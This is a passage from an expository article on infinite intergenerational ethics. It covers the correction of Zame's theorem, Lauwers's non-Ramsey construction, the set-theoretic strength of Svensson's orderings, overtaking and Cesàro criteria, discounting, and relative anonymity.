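Zame's article also contains a stronger claim, which is false. His Theorem 1 stated that if a strict ranking treats rearranged streams alike, whether or not it is complete, the pairs it does not strictly rank have outer measure 1. Zame summarised the result for complete orderings by saying that they make almost all pairs equally good, which would leave them nearly useless even if somebody could find one.

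Greinecker and Nielsen gave a counterexample in 2025, and their correction appeared in May 2026 in *Theoretical Economics*, which had published Zame's article. They change Svensson's proof slightly by first grouping together all streams that are finite rearrangements of each other. The grading principle then becomes a partial order of the groups, and Szpilrajn's theorem for partial orders extends it to a complete ranking in which no two groups are equally good. A stream therefore ties only with its own finite rearrangements. There are countably many finite rearrangements, and each has probability 0 of turning one random stream into another, so this ordering strictly ranks almost all pairs.

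Zame correctly showed that the set of pairs in which x is better has inner measure 0, and so does the set in which y is better. His mistake was to conclude that their union must also have inner measure 0. This holds for measurable sets, but two non-measurable sets can together fill the whole space even if neither contains a set of positive probability. In Greinecker and Nielsen's ordering, the two sets fill the space except for ties. One of two random streams is better with probability 1, but the event that the first is better has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, so it has no defined probability.

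Zame's other theorems still hold. His proof that no ordering is measurable assumes, for contradiction, that one is, and this assumption makes the step about inner measure valid. The two conclusions about explicitness depend only on this later theorem, so they also hold.

### Lauwers and the non-Ramsey set

Lauwers derives a different irregular set, called non-Ramsey, without using probabilities. It is named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theorem in 1928 showing that if we sort all the pairs of numbers from an infinite set into two classes, some infinite subset has all its pairs in the same class. The same is true of triples, or groups of any other finite size. Given the axiom of choice, it can fail when we sort infinite subsets instead. A collection of infinite sets of positive integers is non-Ramsey if every infinite set of positive integers has an infinite subset that belongs to the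 collection and another that does not. Adrian Mathias proved in 1977 that Solovay's first model contains no such collection.

To get one from an ordering of streams, Lauwers assigns two streams of zeros and ones to each infinite set of numbers. For example, let S be the set {1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, ...}. Each number in S starts a new block of generations: 1–2, 3–5, 6–9, 10–14, 15–20 and so on. The first stream gives utility 1 to the generations in the odd-numbered blocks (the first, third, fifth and so on) and 0 to the others. The second stream gives 1 to those in the even-numbered blocks and 0 to the others. We put S in N if the second stream is better than the first.

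Suppose that S is in N and we remove the number 1 from it. The blocks now start at generation 3, so the new first stream gives utility 1 to generations 3–5, 10–14 and so on, which makes it identical to the old second stream. The new second stream gives utility 1 to generations 6–9, 15–20 and so on. It is the old first stream with generations 1 and 2 reduced to 0, so it is at most as good as the old first stream. Because S is in N, the old first stream is worse than the old second one. The new second stream is therefore worse than the new first one, so the smaller set is not in N.

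If S is not in N, we need an infinite subset of S that is in N. Suppose first that the two streams are equally good. Removing 6 and 10, then 28 and 36, and so on from S merges blocks, so that the generations in blocks 3, 7, 11, ... lose their utility in the first stream and gain it in the second. This affects infinitely many generations, so the second stream is now better.

In the remaining case, the first stream is better. Removing 1 swaps the roles of the streams, but it also takes generations 1 and 2 from the better stream, which might reverse the ranking. So we remove 10 and 15 as well, which moves the five generations 10–14 from the worse stream to the better one. By finite anonymity, two of them make up for generations 1 and 2, so the second stream is now better. (For other sets, we may need to remove more pairs of numbers before the gains are large enough.) In every case, then, S and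 one of its infinite subsets differ in whether they belong to N, which makes N non-Ramsey.

The proof needs less than strong Pareto. It uses infinite Pareto in the tie case, and elsewhere only the requirement that one stream is at least as good as another if nobody is worse off in it. Lauwers includes this requirement in his version of infinite Pareto. His result is therefore stronger than Zame's when every utility is 0 or 1, because Zame assumes strong Pareto in that case. Zame's result is stronger when utilities can be anything from 0 to 1, because it then needs only weak Pareto.

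Dubey (2011), in *Fleurbaey–Michel Conjecture on Equitable Weak Paretian Social Welfare Order*, found exactly which domains of utility levels allow an explicit ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. They are the same domains that allow a social welfare function with these properties. On any other domain, an ordering that satisfies the two axioms yields a non-Ramsey set. Economists still use such sets to test whether an ordering is non-constructive. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) applies this test to axioms that favour a more equal distribution among generations.

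### How much choice does the ordering need?

To construct his models, Solovay assumed that set theory remains consistent if we add an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable infinite number too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. The standard axioms can't prove that one exists. Serafin (2024), in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice*, calls this virtually the weakest hypothesis of its kind that set theorists consider, but Zame's and Lauwers's conclusions about dependent choice both relied on it.

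In *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2023) removed the assumption by deriving a third irregular set, one without the Baire property. This property is defined with a topological notion of smallness instead of probability 0. A set of streams of zeros and ones is nowhere dense if we can extend any finite beginning to a longer one that no stream in the set has. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A meagre set can still have probability 1, as does the set of streams in which the share of ones tends to one half. A set is open if each stream in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership, and a set has the Baire property if it differs from an open set only by a meagre set.

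With strong Pareto, the argument closely follows Zame's. If a set has the Baire property and contains all finite rearrangements of its streams, then either the set or its complement is meagre. This fact replaces the zero-one law. Flipping generation 1's utility keeps meagre sets meagre, so the same contradiction follows. The weaker axioms required another method. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Paretian Social Welfare Relations and Baire Property*, adapted Lauwers's alternating blocks to obtain a set without the Baire property from infinite Pareto when utilities are zeros and ones, and from weak Pareto when utilities can be any integers.

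This matters because Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that a model in which every set of real numbers is measurable requires an inaccessible cardinal, but a model in which every set has the Baire property does not. As Serafin explains, one can construct the second model from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms alone. Dependent choice holds in that model, and the orderings do not exist in it. So if the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms are consistent, adding dependent choice to them is not enough to prove Svensson's theorem. Lauwers's theorem could not have shown this by itself, because it is not known whether a model with no non-Ramsey sets requires an inaccessible cardinal.

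Dubey and Laguzzi describe a model that contains non-measurable sets, non-Ramsey sets and sets without the Baire property, but no ordering of zero-one streams that satisfies even infinite Pareto and finite anonymity. Their proof of the Baire result uses such an ordering to construct a set that is irregular in a more demanding way. Whenever we fix the utilities of some generations and leave infinitely many others free, following a certain pattern, some of the resulting streams belong to the set and others do not. The model has no ordering because it contains no set this irregular. The existence of an ordering is therefore a stronger assumption than the existence of all three kinds of irregular set together.

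It is also weaker than the full axiom of choice, because a free ultrafilter is enough to define an ordering, and free ultrafilters can exist in models where the axiom fails. Serafin studied a related class of orderings, those that satisfy finite anonymity and strong equity. Strong equity favours narrowing the gap between two generations whatever the total gain or loss. Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal is consistent, he proved that such an ordering can exist even when there is no free ultrafilter on the positive integers.

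## What does the theorem show for infinite ethics?

Economists disagree about the value of Svensson's theorem. According to Lauwers, the proof "contributes almost nothing" to the discussion of how to rank infinite streams. He argues that how to rank them is a moral question, so the answer shouldn't depend on the axiom of choice, and only explicitly definable criteria belong in the debate. That excludes any complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and a strong enough Pareto axiom. Lauwers would start from an incomplete ranking, which leaves open the questions that the other axioms don't settle.

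Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura were more optimistic in *The possibility of ordering infinite utility streams* (2004). They called continuity and representation by numbers "technical rather than ethical in nature" and did not consider their absence a serious shortcoming in an ordering. In the 2005 version, they added that strong Pareto and finite anonymity are "on much more solid ground". They therefore kept completeness and asked which other moral axioms an ordering can satisfy.

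The strict transfer principle states that a stream improves when a better-off generation gives some of its utility to a worse-off one, as long as the giver does not end up below the receiver. Szpilrajn's theorem can be applied only if the rankings it adds never contradict the grading principle. Suppose that a series of transfers, finite rearrangements and Pareto improvements led from a stream back to itself. Transfers and rearrangements involve only finitely many generations and leave their total utility unchanged, so they could not cancel a Pareto improvement, and the series can't contain one. It can't contain a transfer either, because each transfer lowers the sum of these generations' squared utilities, and rearrangements leave that sum the same. The rankings are therefore consistent, and by Szpilrajn's theorem some ordering extends them all.

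The transfer principle rules out placing (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, ...) above (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, ...), one of the odd rankings that strong Pareto and finite anonymity allow. A transfer turns the first stream into (0.45, 0.45, 0.5, 0.5, ...), which the principle ranks higher, and the second stream is a Pareto improvement on that. But the principle does not rank (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, ...) against (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, ...). Bossert and colleagues offer two further axioms that rank this pair in opposite ways. Their equity axiom states that narrowing the gap between two generations never makes a stream worse, even if the better-off generation loses more than the other gains. With strong Pareto, it implies the transfer principle and puts the second stream higher. Their additivity axiom states that adding the same utilities to two streams that differ in finitely many places does not change their ranking.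 With strong Pareto and finite anonymity, it puts the first stream higher, but it conflicts with the transfer principle because it makes a stream exactly as good after a transfer as before. Each of the two axioms is compatible with strong Pareto, finite anonymity and completeness.

In these examples, the rankings follow from the axioms by short explicit arguments that don't use Szpilrajn's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that the remaining pairs can also be ranked without contradiction, but gives no reason to rank any of them one way rather than the other. So Lauwers is right that it doesn't help us decide which of two streams is better. Svensson's proof still has a place in the debate, because it shows that equal treatment and strong Pareto are compatible with completeness, while Diamond's theorem might suggest otherwise.

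Bossert and colleagues also point out that some of their orderings violate continuity or representability only when comparing streams that differ in infinitely many places. This defence is weaker than it seems, because those are the only comparisons for which a utilitarian needs Svensson's theorem. If two streams differ in only finitely many places, a utilitarian can add up the differences.

### Giving up completeness

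The simplest explicit rules compare two streams up to some date and require that no later generation be worse off in the higher-ranked one. Lauwers illustrates them with three streams. The first starts with 3,001 generations at 0.3, the second with 2,000 at 0.2, and the third with 1,000 at 0.1 followed by 1,000 at 0.3. All later generations have 0.5. The grading principle does not rank any two of these streams. A utilitarian can add up how far the generations fall short of 0.5, which gives 600.2, 600 and 600. The second and third streams are then equally good, and both are better than the first. If we compare the worst-off generations instead, the first stream is best and the third is worst.

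Such rules can't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because each is worse for infinitely many generations. Comparing running totals may help. The first stream leads at odd dates and the two are level at even dates, so the result depends on how we make the comparison:

- **Overtaking**, in the strict form used by Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, ranks a stream higher only if its total is strictly higher at every date from some point on. It leaves this pair unranked.
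- **Catching-up**, which some economists also call overtaking, requires only that the total be at least as high from then on. It ranks the first stream higher.
- **Fixed-step catching-up** makes the same comparison only at dates k, 2k, 3k and so on, for some fixed k. With k = 2 the totals are always equal, so the streams are equally good.

The third rule avoids the impatience of the second, but it violates stationarity, the requirement that a first generation with the same utility in both streams make no difference to their ranking. Suppose we add a generation with utility 0 at the start of both streams. They become (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Under the fixed-step rule, the first of these is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is a Pareto improvement on the second. The first stream is therefore now better than the second, although the two were equally good before we added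 the generation. Asheim and colleagues defend stationarity because a society that applies the same ranking at every date needs it to be consistent over time. Otherwise it might choose a plan and then want to abandon it after one generation, although nothing unexpected had happened.

### Weakening Pareto

With a weaker Pareto axiom, we can sometimes keep completeness and still define the ranking explicitly. Ranking streams by their lowest utility works if utilities are whole numbers from 1 upwards. But it ranks (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) as equally good, although every generation after the first is better off in the former.

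In October 2026 Dubey and Laguzzi published a function that ranks this pair correctly. It counts the generations at level 1 and favours the stream with fewer. If both streams have the same finite number, it counts the generations at level 2, and so on. If the streams have equal counts below some level and both have infinitely many generations at that level, they are equally good. Dubey and Laguzzi turn this ranking into numbers by listing countably many benchmarks, each a finite sequence of counts followed by infinities. A stream gets 1/2 if it is at least as good as the first benchmark, another 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, and so on. Whenever one stream is better than another, it meets some benchmark that the other does not, so its number is higher.

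This function satisfies stationarity and is indifferent even to infinite rearrangements. However, it ignores many improvements. If the only levels are 0 and 1, every stream with infinitely many zeros gets the same value, so the function ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) as equally good.

The function ranks a stream higher whenever all but finitely many generations gain and none loses. A function can have this property and satisfy finite anonymity exactly when the possible utilities contain no copy of the integers' order, meaning that every non-empty set of possible levels has a lowest or a highest member. A smallest unit of utility isn't enough to guarantee this, because the set of all integers has no lowest or highest member. On any other domain, every ordering with these two properties is non-constructive. Under stronger Pareto axioms, such functions exist on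 fewer domains. If the axiom also applies when infinitely many generations don't gain but they make up a vanishing share of the total, a function exists only if the number of utility levels is finite.

To keep continuity in the supremum distance, we can require a strict improvement only when everyone gains at least some fixed amount. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, calls this axiom uniform Pareto. The Cesàro average of a stream is the limit of the average utility of the first T generations as T increases. Both alternating streams have an average of 1/2, so ranking by this average makes them equally good. Nakamura proved that, among streams that have such an average, ranking by it is the only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto, finite anonymity, continuity and two further axioms. Under the first, adding the same amount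 to one generation's utility in both streams does not change their ranking. For the second, suppose we replace all utilities after date T in each stream with that stream's average up to T. If x is then at least as good as y for every T from some date onwards, the original x must be at least as good as the original y.

A gain to finitely many generations doesn't change the long-run average. Ranking by the average also makes (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) equally good, although everyone is better off in the first, because utilities that shrink towards zero average to zero. Some streams have no long-run average. If generations 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on have utility 1 and the rest have 0, the average over the generations so far keeps moving between about 0.09 and 0.91.

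Nakamura gives several explicit ways to rank these streams too. One of them assigns each stream the lowest level that its running average keeps approaching. This is 1/11 both for the stream just described and for the same stream with its zeros and ones swapped. The two streams add up to (1, 1, 1, ...), which has the value 1 rather than 2/11, so the values are not additive. Nakamura proves that additive extensions exist, but his proof uses the axiom of choice, and he leaves open whether the axiom is needed. Lauwers's earlier work indicates that some form of choice is needed. For streams of zeros and ones, an additive extension assigns a size to every set of generations, with size 0 for every finite set, and Lauwers reports that such measures are non-constructible.

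### Giving up equal treatment

Discounting satisfies strong Pareto, completeness and continuity, and can be defined in one line. Koopmans showed that it follows from five axioms, which Lauwers presents in a version from 1972. They are continuity, stationarity and three others:

- The first generation's utility sometimes makes a difference.
- If no generation is worse off in one stream than in another, that stream is at least as good.
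- The ranking of utilities for the first generation, for the first two, or for all after the first does not depend on what the remaining generations have.

Every ordering of bounded streams that satisfies all five ranks them by

(1 − α)[u(x1) + αu(x2) + α²u(x3) + ...],

where α is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and u is a continuous function that never decreases.

If u(x) = x, the alternating streams have values 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α), so the one that starts with 1 is always better. With α = 0.99, the values are about 0.503 and 0.497. Both approach 1/2 as α approaches 1. Nakamura notes that, in the same limit, the discounted value of every stream with a Cesàro average approaches that average.

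An example from Lauwers shows that a discount factor α close to 1 still leaves a bias against the distant future. A society can preserve a forest and have utility 0.25 forever. Or it can have utility 0.1 for n generations while it waits, 1 for the next n generations while it cuts at full capacity, and 0 forever after the forest is gone. With α near 1, the best choice of n gives the second plan a discounted value of about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for preservation, so the society destroys the forest. The best n is about 80 if α = 0.99 and about 800 if α = 0.999, so less discounting only delays the destruction.

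Koopmans preferred on ethical grounds to treat generations alike, but thought the mathematics prevented it. In his Nobel lecture, he called the resulting neglect of distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". Arrow argued for discounting on moral grounds. If an investment by the first generation benefits all later ones, the undiscounted gains are infinite and could justify almost any sacrifice by the first. His argument is an objection to adding up utilities rather than to equal treatment. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity do not rank (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, ...) against (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...), so they don't require the first generation to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 so that the others can rise to 0.6.

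### Are the gaps real?

Svensson's theorem shows that strong Pareto and finite anonymity are consistent with the view that every pair of streams has a correct ranking, even if nobody can state the rule behind it. Zame's results about definability do not refute this view, but it is hard to see what would make one ordering correct. In the ultrafilter proof, for example, the ranking of some pairs depends on which sets of dates we count as large, and there seems to be no moral reason to prefer one choice to another.

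Alternatively, we could call one stream better than another only if every ordering that satisfies the axioms ranks it higher. This takes us back to the grading principle, or to a more complete preorder if we accept more axioms. A survey by Marcus Pivato and Marc Fleurbaey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024), includes several results of this kind, in which every ranking that satisfies the chosen axioms must be compatible with a core relation. On this view, the gaps in the core reflect a lack of moral reasons, whether or not anyone can describe a way to fill them. Lauwers argues instead from the fact that the complete orderings are non-constructive. To conclude that we should do without them, he also needs the premise that people must be able to apply a moral criterion.

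Asheim and colleagues give another reason to accept gaps, which does not depend on what we can describe. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan wrote in 1997 about infinitely many "locations" of value, which may be times or people. Times have a natural order, but people scattered across an infinite universe do not. We have to number the people to write their utilities as a stream, and the numbering should not affect which outcome is better. Rearranging two streams in the same way must therefore leave their ranking unchanged, a requirement that Asheim and colleagues call strong relative anonymity. Unrestricted anonymity is more demanding because the ranking must stay the same even if we rearrange only one of the streams.

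Overtaking violates this requirement. It ranks (1.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), since the first outcome's running total is always higher. If we renumber the people so that those in even places come slightly earlier, the same two outcomes become (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Now the second outcome's running total is always higher, so the ranking reverses, although nobody's utility has changed.

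No complete ordering can satisfy both strong relative anonymity and infinite Pareto. Suppose that everyone has utility 0 or 1, and compare two outcomes in which the people who have 1 in the first are exactly those who have 0 in the second, with infinitely many people in each group. A renumbering can exchange the two outcomes, so by strong relative anonymity neither can be better than the other. In a complete ordering, they must then be equally good. Now divide the people into three infinite groups, A, B and C. Giving 1 to A and C is better than giving it to A alone, by infinite Pareto, and exactly as good as giving it to B alone. Similarly, giving 1 to B and C is better than giving it to B alone, and exactly as good as giving it to A alone. Giving 1 to A alone would therefore be better than giving it to B alone, which would be better than giving it to A alone, a contradiction.

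All of Svensson's orderings therefore depend on how we number the people. If the numbering is arbitrary, no complete ordering can meet the other requirements, not even one that we cannot define explicitly. The alternating streams must then be unranked, since the same argument rules out a tie.

Useful comparisons are still possible. Asheim and colleagues propose that x is at least as good as y if some finite group of people has at least as high a total in x as in y, and so does every larger finite group that contains it. Their rule ranks (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) above (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), because the first person has 2 more in the first stream than in the second, while everyone else combined has only 1 less, in whatever order we count them.

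It is less clear that the same requirement should apply to generations. Suppose 99 generations in every hundred have utility 1 in one stream, only the remaining one does in another, and all others have utility 0. Relative anonymity leaves these streams unranked, although the first stream's running total grows 99 times as fast. Asheim and colleagues think the order of counting shouldn't matter if we treat generations equally. But a utilitarian could reply that we can use the order of time to measure how common well-being is without favouring anyone for living early. The Cesàro average does this, and ranks the first stream higher, at 0.99 against 0.01.
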